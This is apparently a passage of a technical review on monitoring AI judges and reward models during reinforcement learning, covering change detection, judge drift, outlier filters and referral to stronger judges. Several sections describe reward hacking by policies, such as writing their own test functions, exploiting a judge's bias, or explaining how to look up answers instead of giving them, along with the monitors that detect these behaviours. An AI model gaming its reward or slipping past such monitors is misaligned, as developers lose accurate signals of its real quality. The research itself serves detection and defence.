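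With α = 0.1, the alarm sounds at a wealth of 10. Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is 1. If every observation is 0.6, the wealth grows by 10% each time and passes 10 at the 25th observation. If observations alternate between 0.6 and 0.4, each pair multiplies the wealth by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the wealth slowly shrinks.

*E-detectors* (2022) adds CUSUM's restarts to this method. If the wealth has fallen below 1, the next bet starts again from 1. Stopping at a wealth of 100 then guarantees an average run length of at least 100 observations. Without restarts, the same threshold guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee is much stricter, but the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls e-detectors the first methods with a proven average run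 length for many problems where the distribution's shape is unknown.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared an e-process with repeated testing on simulated data streams. In borderline cases, repeated testing reached a diagnosis in 63% of runs, and those diagnoses were split almost evenly between two opposite answers. The e-process had no false alarms. Oda puts its extra delay at 20%, although a chart of clear-cut changes shows delays 1.8 to 2.6 times as long.

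### Attributing a change to the system or the judge

Companies also use judges to monitor finished products such as chatbots. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses two groups of e-processes to tell which has happened.

The main group monitors the product, which Li calls the system. A cheap judge scores every item, and a strong judge scores a random 30% of them to correct the cheap judge's errors. Each combination of topic and criterion has its own e-process, which tests whether quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level on a scale from 0 to 1. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, has six topics and five criteria, so it needs 30 e-processes. Each must reach a wealth of 300 to raise an alarm, which keeps the overall false-alarm probability at 10%.

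The other group monitors the strong judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human labels. After every fifth item in the stream, the current judge scores one of 200 anchors, drawn at random. For a judge's score y and a human label h, the e-processes bet on

g = (y − h + 1)/2

which is 0.5 when the two agree, higher when the judge is more generous and lower when it is harsher. The normal value of g is its average over all the anchors at the start. There are two e-processes for each criterion, one for a rise and one for a fall. The ten for HelpSteer2 need a wealth of 100 each.

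A worse product cannot affect g, because neither the anchors nor their labels come from the product. A changed judge, however, can trigger both groups, since the main group also relies on its scores. The main alarm may even come first. Li therefore adds a guard window of W items after the main alarm and defines three verdicts:

- **None**, if neither group raises an alarm.
- **Judge**, if the anchors raise an alarm before the main group does, or within W items after it.
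- **System**, if the main group raises an alarm and the anchors do not raise one by the end of the window.

If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the intended verdict is "judge", because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. A real decline in the product can then go unreported until the developer recalibrates the judge.

### Results for changed judges

Li tested the method on saved scores for 1,498 chatbot responses from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items and changed after the first 300. Li repeated each condition 60 times.

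In one test, replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by up to 0.07. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2, after a median of 498 items (about 100 anchor scorings), and in 50 of 60 runs on TL;DR, after a median of 555 items (about 111 anchor scorings). The 60 detections on HelpSteer2 probably include two alarms raised before the change, since another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%. No run attributed the change to the system, but Li notes that this was partly inevitable, because the main group is tested only for falls in scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

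The harder test used the same model with a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score whenever two seemed to fit. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product also got worse. The table shows the number of runs in which the drop in scores was wrongly attributed to the system.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
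|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the widest window, the attribution was correct in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2. For TL;DR, Li reports 240 of 240, but the results table contains only 120 such runs, all correct. Because the TL;DR scores shifted more, the anchors detected the change sooner, with a median delay of 205 items instead of 370.

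When only the product got worse, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR, regardless of the window. Most of the other runs missed the decline, and two on each dataset wrongly attributed it to the judge.

Li also compared the anchor e-processes with two older methods on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every score at the 5% level, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The other was a Page–Hinkley test with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2, then for TL;DR.

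| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-processes | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The z-test seems to have missed changes only because it had already raised a false alarm in the remaining runs.

The method fails if the anchors are scored too infrequently. With 50 anchors and one scoring every 20 items, it detected the new model in only 7% of runs. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, this setup wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2. Li changed the number of anchors and the frequency of scoring together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Frequency probably matters more, since scoring an anchor every 20 items gives only 45 anchor scores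 after the change, and the method needed about 100 to detect the new model.

Two features of the simulation may make the method look better than it is. First, all changes came after 300 items. The bets depend on the average of past gaps, so a longer quiet period would probably slow detection. Second, an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same saved score. A live judge's scores vary, so a single pass over the anchors gives a slightly inaccurate normal value, and an e-process that runs long enough will detect that inaccuracy. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce it.

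A developer could detect a change without the human labels by comparing each new score with the judge's earlier score for the same anchor. Because the labels are constant, only the judge's scores can move the average gap. The labels are useful for deciding whether the judge's new version is better or worse than the old one.

### Applying the method to training

A policy in training should improve, unlike a finished product, whose score should stay steady. Suppose the average score of a policy's rollouts varies between steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 and rises by 0.01 per step. A CUSUM with the settings used above would raise an alarm at about step 15, when the score has risen by only 0.15. The alarm would be correct, since the distribution has changed, but we couldn't tell from it whether anything is wrong.

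Oda divides the changes that can trigger such an alarm into real drift, where the rule linking inputs to outputs changes, and virtual drift, where only the inputs change. A judge's inputs are responses and its outputs are scores, so a new version of the judge causes real drift, while training the policy causes virtual drift at every step. Page–Hinkley and other tests that monitor a single stream of errors cannot distinguish the two. Oda's method can, because it compares both the inputs and their link to the outputs with those of an earlier period. It also has a third diagnosis, "incomparable", for inputs that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. Long training may well lead to that diagnosis, because the policy's responses can become very different from those it wrote at the start.

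Anchors avoid this problem because they never change. If the policy's average score rises by 0.10 while the anchors' average rises by 0.07, an upward shift in the judge's scoring may account for most of the policy's apparent progress. Anchors also require little extra computation during training. In one experiment described below, the policy generates 512 rollouts per step. Scoring one anchor for every five rollouts would increase calls to the judge by a fifth, and at that rate Li's median delay of about 500 items would be about one training step. Scoring all 200 anchors once every ten steps would add only 4%.

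For GRPO, though, a change in how the judge ranks responses matters more than a uniform shift in its scores, which cancels out within each group. When Li replaced the model, average scores rose by similar amounts for helpfulness (0.064) and verbosity (0.072), but the correlation between old and new scores was 0.88 for helpfulness and only 0.46 for verbosity. The anchor e-processes would respond similarly to both shifts, although the new judge ranked responses very differently on verbosity. (Random error may explain part of the low correlation.) An anchor set for GRPO could include several responses to each prompt, so that the developer can check whether the judge still ranks them in the same order.

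### What anchors cannot detect

Steady scores on the anchors show that the judge still scores old responses as it used to. They provide no evidence about how it scores new kinds of response, and a policy in training produces many of these.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies for 600 steps on the scores of fixed reward models. To measure real quality, they used the average of two larger reward models, which they call the gold reward. They then calculated how much of the increase in the training score had no counterpart in the gold reward:

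1 − (increase in gold reward)/(increase in training score)

where both scores are in standard deviations. If the training score rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1, the result is 0.5.

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and reward model. In one run, it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The gold reward stopped rising at about step 370, but the training score kept rising.

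One of the reward models gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, and the policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. During training, the share of simple factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for the Qwen policy and from 21% to 98% for the Llama policy. The reward models did not change, so anchors would have received the same scores at step 600 as at step 0, and Li's method would have found no evidence that the judge had changed.

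Testing the policy on new prompts does not show whether its answers have improved if the same judge scores them. In *Rubric-Grounded RL*, scores on held-out prompts rose along with the training scores, which suggests that the policy had not merely memorised its training prompts. But scores on new prompts would also rise if the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors. The paper acknowledges that it does not measure how well its judge agrees with people or with other judges.

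Detecting this kind of error takes trusted labels for the policy's current responses. Wang and colleagues randomly selected rollouts during training, replaced their scores with the gold reward, and added a penalty if the original score had been far too high. Checking 20% of rollouts with a small penalty produced a win rate about four points higher, according to separate AI judges, than checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large.

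Detection alone takes far fewer labels. According to JMP, CUSUM needs about 140 observations to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. A run with 600 steps and 512 rollouts per step produces more than 300,000 rollouts, and human labels for a few hundred of them could be enough to detect a growing gap between the judge's scores and people's.

| Anchor scores | Judge's scores minus human labels on new rollouts | Likely explanation |
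|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Changes in the scores reflect the policy's real quality |
| Higher | Higher by a similar amount | The judge has become more generous |
| Steady | Higher | An unchanged judge overrates new kinds of response |
| Higher | Higher by much more | Both |

A similar problem occurs in medicine. If an algorithm warns that a patient is at high risk, doctors may treat the patient and prevent the predicted outcome, which makes the warning look wrong. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) therefore monitor how often the outcome occurs among patients with the same predicted risk, instead of the overall error rate. They prove this remains valid under certain assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat, even when the mix of patients changes. Their version of CUSUM also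 recalculates its threshold over time and allows for uncertainty about normal performance.

The equivalent for a judge is to monitor the average human label among rollouts with the same score. If the policy really improves, more rollouts get an 8, but those with an 8 should be at least as good as before. They may be slightly better, because fewer of them got their 8 by luck. A fall in the average human label among the 8s is therefore a warning sign, even while the average score rises. The developer has to choose the rollouts for labelling at random within each score, or the selection could cause a trend.

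### The onset of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. We can treat its onset as a change-point, but it usually spreads gradually, so the exact step at which it starts depends on how we define onset.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack the reward. They recorded 325 training runs with small Qwen models on programming problems. The rewards came from code tests with deliberate loopholes, not from an AI judge. In most runs, the policy could write its own test function, and in the others it could pass by memorising the examples in the prompt. A program used a more thorough set of tests to label every rollout as correct, hacking or neither.

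The onset of hacking varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed. Deng and colleagues had ten runs for each of eight training recipes, and repeatedly split each group of ten into two sets of five. The median onsets of the two sets differed by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. A developer who has seen hacking begin at step 200 in one run therefore cannot assume that the next run will be safe until then.

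SimHack predicts the onset before training starts:

1. It estimates how likely the untrained policy is to give a correct, hacking or other response to each prompt.
2. It draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for all prompts, using effects estimated from ten real runs of a smaller model. For example, success at hacking one problem can make hacking more likely on others.
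4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the end of the planned training, and simulates 100 such runs.

The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average across the eight recipes, compared with 23.5% when five real runs predicted the other five. If hacking never became dominant in a run, its last step counted as the onset. Both methods were off by exactly zero for one recipe, probably because most of its runs never reached the onset. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

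The comparison favours the simulator, because a median of five runs is a noisy prediction, while 100 simulated runs average out most of the noise. Even predicting each set of five real runs from the centre of all ten would leave an error of roughly half of 23.5%, so SimHack is about as accurate as this test can measure. For the 20th percentile of the onset, which matters more to a developer who wants to stop in time, SimHack did only slightly better than five real runs (a loss of 0.079 versus 0.083). But it needs much less compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total and served for all the recipes, whereas five runs of the larger model take about 245 GPU-hours for each recipe.

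The predictions also helped delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used them to choose four ways of ordering the training problems. In real training, the median onset of hacking was, on average, 96.6% later with these orders than with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

When rewards come from a judge, usually no program can label which rollouts are hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding a known bias to a judge. Their reward was the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as self-praise, certain words or a particular format. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature exceed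 their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

Hacking occurred in six of eight runs, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. The choice of thresholds hardly affected the onset in some runs, but for the format bias the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. The method used the ordinary score to measure quality, so it does not account for biases the judge already had.

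The researchers then asked AI agents to find the onset from training logs that contained the responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best agent compared early and late responses, guessed what the policy was exploiting and narrowed down the step at which this began. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. In the sixth, which involved the format bias, it was 82 steps late but still within the range of possible onsets. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs involved hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often the agents would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

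## When an unusual result is a real improvement

Reward hacking and real progress both raise a policy's scores. Likewise, within a single group of rollouts, a response that is far better than the others and one that the judge has badly overrated both appear as one high score among low ones. A filter that removes scores far from the rest would remove either one.

### The argument for rejection

The case for rejecting distant scores rests on three premises:

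1. Errors are rare.
2. Correct scores lie close together.
3. Errors often lie far from the correct scores.

If all three hold, a distant score is probably an error. This is usually a good argument for repeated scorings of one response.

The second premise can fail when the scores are for different rollouts, because each rollout has its own correct score. If a policy solves a problem once in 20 attempts, most of its correct scores are low, and the few high ones are far from the rest. Errors are rare, but so are successes, so the argument works only if successes are even rarer than errors.

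### Comparing the two rates

Suppose a judge passes or fails each rollout. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt, ρ₊ the rate at which the judge passes incorrect responses and ρ₋ the rate at which it fails correct ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pass is deserved is

p(1 − ρ₋) / (p(1 − ρ₋) + (1 − p)ρ₊)

Take a judge with ρ₊ = 1% and ρ₋ = 10%, and 10,000 rollouts.

| Success rate | Correct responses that pass | Incorrect responses that pass | Share of passes that are deserved |
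|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The judge is equally accurate in both rows. A pass is more likely to be a success than an error whenever the success rate is above about 1.1%.

The formula does not include the distance between the pass and the other scores. If the judge's errors are independent and the success rate is known, a lone pass among five rollouts is as likely to be deserved as any other pass on that prompt. Its being alone matters only because it suggests that the success rate is low, and a developer can estimate that rate better from earlier rollouts.

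The error rates that El Mansouri and colleagues measured for two reward models show how much depends on the judge.

| Reward model | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Success rate above which a pass is probably deserved | Share of deserved passes at a success rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 3.2% | 88% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 24% | 44% |

When a policy succeeds once in five attempts and the judge passes only one of them, that pass is probably right if the judge is AceMath-7B and probably wrong if it is Llama3.1-8B-ORM. A rule that uses only the five scores treats both cases the same.

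A pass can be worth keeping even if it is probably wrong. In the 0.1% row, 92% of passes are errors, but a correct response is still 90 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one. If the errors fall on incorrect responses at random, they mainly slow learning, as Rad and colleagues concluded, whereas deleting the passes would stop it. Deletion is easier to justify when the judge passes one kind of incorrect response more often than others, because training then reinforces that kind.

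### One success among five

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem in five rollouts and succeeds in one. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and all five are correct.

GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.2 from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of 0.4, so the success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5.

The median and the MAD are both 0, so the Hampel rule deletes the success. The four remaining scores are equal, so the group provides no training signal.

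The same thing happens in every group of five with pass-or-fail rewards. If three rollouts succeed and two fail, the rule deletes the failures, and the remaining scores are again equal. In groups of eight, the rule keeps both successes and failures only when there are four of each. With a success rate of 10%, about 57% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, but only 0.5% split evenly. The rule would remove nearly all of the training signal even if the judge never made a mistake.

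Setting a minimum for the scaled MAD does not make the rule selective here. The rule never rejects anything if the minimum is one third or more, and it still deletes the minority in every uneven group if the minimum is smaller.

MC-GRPO has the opposite problem. When the MAD is 0, it divides by the tiny constant δ alone, so the failures get an advantage of 0 and the success gets 1/δ. Kim describes no separate treatment for a MAD of 0 and gives no value for δ. The last row of the table assumes δ = 0.0001.

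| Method | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2 | −0.5 |
| Hampel rule, then GRPO | Deleted | 0 |
| Median baseline, no division | +1 | 0 |
| MC-GRPO | +10,000 | 0 |

Kim used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so an advantage of 10,000 does not make the training step 10,000 times as long. The problem is that it can change how much one prompt counts relative to another. On Math-500, where answers either passed or failed, all groups with mixed results get the same inflated weight. This preserves the balance between them but makes the KL penalty almost irrelevant.

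On GSM8K, an answer could also earn 1.5. Rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2 have a MAD of 0.5 and give advantages of −3, 0 and +1. Rewards of 0, 0 and 2 have a MAD of 0 and give advantages of 0, 0 and +20,000. If the code follows the formula, the policy learns almost entirely from groups like the second.

The results are consistent with this. On GSM8K, Kim's median version of Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by a measure of spread, was more accurate than MC-GRPO in all six comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. On Math-500, it was more accurate in six of nine, by an average of 0.4 points. With mean baselines, Dr. GRPO's lead over GRPO on GSM8K was only 0.5 points. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the division. But it suggests that a developer can get the benefit of a median baseline without risking division by zero.

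Scores on a longer scale can lead to a subtler failure. Suppose a judge gives eight rollouts 2, 3, 4, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 9. The median is 3.5 and the MAD is 0.5, so the Hampel rule keeps scores between 1.28 and 5.72 and deletes the 9. The group still provides a training signal, but the advantage of the 5 rises from +0.43 to +1.74, and that of the two 4s changes from −0.06 to +0.63. If the 9 was deserved, the filter has removed the best example, and training reinforces mediocre ones instead.

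### Filtering by distance from the starting model

Other filters examine the response instead of its score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose. It compresses each response into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, then calculates the reward from that list alone. Its training favours lists that predict which of two responses people preferred, and penalises other information about the text. The aim is to discard features that should not affect the reward, such as length.

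The lists also make it possible to measure how unusual a response is:

1. The starting model, as it was before reinforcement learning, writes a set of responses. The code calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their lists.
2. For the list s of a new response, the code calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. If the starting model's lists follow a bell curve in d dimensions, D² follows a known distribution (chi-squared with d degrees of freedom). The code flags a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time.
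4. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

The Mahalanobis distance measures a shift in each direction relative to how much the starting responses vary in that direction. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second.

Miao and colleagues trained policies from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and examined their responses on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. The hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while the policies' other responses lay close to the starting model's. When an ordinary reward model supplied the rewards, MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping training when MOP rose sharply produced a better policy than training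 with a KL penalty.

They also used the distance, D, as a penalty, making the reward r − γD, where r is InfoRM's score and γ sets the penalty's strength. This is closer to bounding than to rejection, since a distant response can still earn a high reward if its score is high enough.

Some results suggest the penalty does little harm to good responses. On prompts that asked for help, policies trained with InfoRM showed no visible hacking even without the penalty. A penalty that suppressed good responses should have made these policies worse. With GPT-4 as the judge, the penalised versions won between 26% and 32% of comparisons with the unpenalised ones, lost between 19% and 28%, depending on the model, and tied the rest.

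None of these experiments tests responses that are both excellent and unlike anything the starting model writes. Most of the prompts were everyday requests that can be answered well in a familiar way, and GPT-4's instructions listed three kinds of bad response but no category for unusual good ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that hacked responses are distant, but much weaker evidence that distant responses are hacked. Miao and colleagues found that distance in an ordinary reward model's internal representations was not a reliable sign of hacking.

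The choice of reference also makes false alarms more likely. To make the starting model's lists fit a bell curve better, the researchers removed the most distant ones before calculating μ and Σ. Some of the starting model's legitimate responses would therefore count as outliers.

Training is meant to change what the policy writes. A policy that learned a new method of proof could write responses unlike the starting model's, and this improvement could raise MOP. A direct test would collect responses that experts rate as both excellent and original, and count how many the method flags.

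### Filtering by direction

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, compare rollouts with the rest of the current batch instead of with the starting model. They look for rollouts that would push the policy in an unusual direction. Calculating each rollout's actual effect on the policy is expensive, so the method uses the model's internal representation of the response as a substitute:

1. For each prompt, GEOALIGN pairs every rollout with every other rollout that has a different reward. It subtracts the representation of the lower-scoring one from that of the higher-scoring one, which gives a direction from worse to better.
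2. A small network maps these directions into a space where most of them agree. The code trains this network during each round to distinguish a direction from its reverse.
3. The average direction, weighted by the difference in reward, is the consensus v.
4. Each pair's deviation is 1 − cos(angle between its direction and v), which is 0 for full agreement and 2 for the exact opposite.
5. A rollout's score is the sum of the deviations of all its pairs. The code flags rollouts in the sparse upper tail of these scores.
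6. It replaces each flagged rollout with another from the same prompt. Half of the time this is the unflagged rollout with the highest reward, and otherwise it is a random choice from the remaining unflagged ones.

The experiments used Qwen3 models. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For chat, a reward model supplied the rewards and an AI judge scored the trained policies from 0 to 1.

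| Policy | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, GEOALIGN | Chat, GRPO | Chat, GEOALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.81% | 40.44% | 0.835 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.78% | 55.94% | 0.867 | 0.889 |

The gains in mathematics are small, and more than half of each comes from AIME25, a 30-problem test that is one of six. They also depend on how readily the method flags rollouts. Zhou and colleagues tried five thresholds with the smaller model. It scored 40.44% with the best threshold but between 39.53% and 39.93% with the other four, close to GRPO's 39.81%. However, in a comparison with three random seeds per method, the best threshold was about one point ahead of GRPO after 100 steps, and scores within each method varied by only about 0.2 points.

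The filter was more useful when errors were more common. After the researchers reversed 5% of the mathematics rewards, the filter's lead over GRPO grew from 0.6 to 1.2 points.

Accuracy also depends on what the method does with flagged rollouts. Deleting them gave 39.42%, lower than using no filter, while setting their advantages to zero gave 40.00%. In another test, the researchers trained on extra copies of the flagged rollouts, and accuracy fell only to 39.71%. If most of these rollouts were harmful, the extra copies should have lowered accuracy more.

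### Why GEOALIGN may flag rare successes

GEOALIGN sums over pairs, which puts rare results at a disadvantage. In mathematics, each prompt had 16 rollouts with pass-or-fail rewards. If only one rollout succeeds, it is paired with all 15 failures, while each failure is paired only with it. If all 15 pairs deviate equally from the consensus, the success gets a score 15 times as high as any failure's, simply because it is the only success.

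If GEOALIGN flags the success, it replaces the success with a copy of a failure, since all the other results in the group are failures. All 16 rewards are then zero, so the group provides no training signal. The Hampel rule leads to the same outcome, although GEOALIGN never compares the rewards with their median.

The same arithmetic also complicates the evidence that the method finds errors. When Zhou and colleagues reversed 5% of the rewards, the affected rollouts tended to have high scores. But reversing one reward in a group of 16 failures creates a lone success, which appears in 15 pairs regardless of its direction. The chat experiment is more convincing because the corrupted rollouts still tended to have high scores when nearly every rollout appeared in the same number of pairs. The pair counts were nearly equal because the rewards were continuous.

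Averaging the deviations would remove this disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues tried it, and accuracy fell to 39.48%. They conclude that summing the deviations better identifies rollouts that are disruptive in many comparisons. Since four of their five thresholds also gave results close to GRPO's, the drop may be partly due to chance.

They consider whether the filter suppresses unconventional solutions and argue that it should not, because a correct solution gets a high reward and so helps set the consensus. This argument is persuasive when many rollouts succeed in different ways, but a lone success has little influence on a consensus that comes from the whole batch. They also warn that flagging too readily could discount reasoning that is correct but different.

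Their evidence is a measure called Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If n attempts include c correct ones, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A policy that had lost its alternative methods would probably gain less from extra attempts. With GEOALIGN, Pass@k rose at least as steeply as with GRPO on three competition tests. This is reassuring but indirect, because Pass@k counts correct final answers and not different ways of reaching them.

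A more direct measure is the number of flagged rollouts that were correct. The researchers could have counted these in the mathematics experiments, where a program had checked every answer, but they do not report the number.

### When the reference answer is wrong

In the cases so far, an independent check could in principle establish which scores are correct. At the limits of human knowledge, the check may also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave AI models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and graded the final answers automatically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers had first been marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

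Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, also report broken evaluations after experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks.

*TheoPhysEval* was an evaluation, so the mistakes affected only a reported score. In training, they would affect the rewards. Suppose an answer key contains a human error that the policy usually avoids. Four of five rollouts reach the correct result and score 0, and the fifth repeats the error and scores 1. Deleting the lone success would be right here, but the five scores are the same as in the earlier example, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

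Deleting it would not teach the policy anything, because the four correct answers would still score zero. The policy can learn from them only if the key is corrected, and someone has to check the physics to discover that the key is wrong.

### Referral to a stronger judge

A developer can ask a better judge about a doubtful score instead of deleting it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons before giving a verdict.

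The reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, compares two responses to the same prompt and estimates the difference in reward. It also calculates an uncertainty

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where φ represents the pair of responses, λ is a constant and Σ describes how well the training data cover each direction. The uncertainty u is high for pairs unlike those the model was trained on. If u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses instead. Averaging a response's reward differences from the others in its group gives its advantage.

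This measure of unfamiliarity is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance that InfoRM uses to penalize unfamiliar responses, but here those responses get a more careful assessment instead. The measure also separates unfamiliar pairs from pairs in which the two responses are about equally good. A stronger judge may add little on evenly matched pairs, because people would disagree about them too.

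Xu and colleagues measured how often the combination preferred the better response on two benchmarks. For comparison, they referred the same number of pairs at random.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs referred | Accuracy, uncertain pairs referred | Accuracy, random pairs referred | Time, uncertain pairs referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | – | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
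| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | – | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | – | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | – | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, referring 42.5% of pairs achieved 86% of the gain from referring all of them, in about half the additional time. On RM-Bench, a similar share achieved 69% of the gain. The uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer than random ones, which suggests they were harder.

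The main weakness is that the reward model can be confident and wrong. RM-Bench includes a hard subset in which the worse response has the more appealing style. The reward model alone chose correctly in only 44.9% of these pairs, which is worse than guessing. Referring 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger judge, raised this to 65.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 78.9%. Much of the remaining gap comes from pairs that were not referred.

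The gains were smaller in training. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The table shows its win rate on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests. The untrained policy's win rate was 24.5%.

| Pairs referred | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
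| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Referring 18.3% of pairs took 21,363 calls to DeepSeek-R1 and raised the win rate by 1.7 points. On another test, MT-Bench, the average score rose only from 7.65 to 7.71 out of 10. Random referral sometimes gave a worse policy than no referral, possibly because the method converts each clear verdict from DeepSeek-R1 into a very large reward difference, so a few referred pairs can dominate the group. Chance could also explain differences of this size.

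### Choosing what to refer

Xu and colleagues refer pairs when the reward model is uncertain about them. A developer could also refer outliers, following Iglewicz and Hoaglin's advice to investigate flagged values before discarding them. This requires few extra calls when success is rare. With the judge from the first table and a success rate of 0.1%, about 1.1% of rollouts pass, so referring every pass adds about one call per 100 rollouts.

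A second judge can also make a pass much more reliable. Only 8% of the responses that passed the first judge are correct, but if a second judge has the same error rates and its errors are independent, 89% of the responses that pass both are correct. However, the second judge also wrongly fails 10% of the successes. If both judges favour the same kind of wrong answer, their errors are not independent, and the second pass is much weaker evidence that a response is correct.

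Referring only the passes for a second check cannot recover successes that the first judge failed, such as the physics answers in *TheoPhysEval*. Checking failures at random is inefficient because few of them are errors. At a success rate of 5%, the judge in the example wrongly fails 50 of 10,000 rollouts, which is only one in 189 of its failures. It is more promising to check prompts on which most rollouts agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. Because the policy may be repeating its own mistake, agreement justifies sending the answer to a stronger judge or a human expert, but not accepting it.

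## When agreement between judges hides a systematic error

Robust methods treat scores that differ from the majority as suspect. If most judges make the same mistake, these methods treat the correct scores as suspect.

### The identification limit

As before, a judge's score is the sum of the correct score, an error b that all the judges share, and the judge's own error, here called u. If the correct score were higher by some amount h and b were lower by h, every judge's score would be the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026) use this argument in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* to prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error that varies between responses.

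For example, a panel may score long responses two points higher than short ones. Either long responses are two points better, or every judge overrates them by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so a mean, a median, a filter or a change detector returns the same result.

When most but not all of the judges share the error, the scores show that the judges disagree but not which side is right. Robust methods usually assume that most scores are good, so they favor the wrong side.

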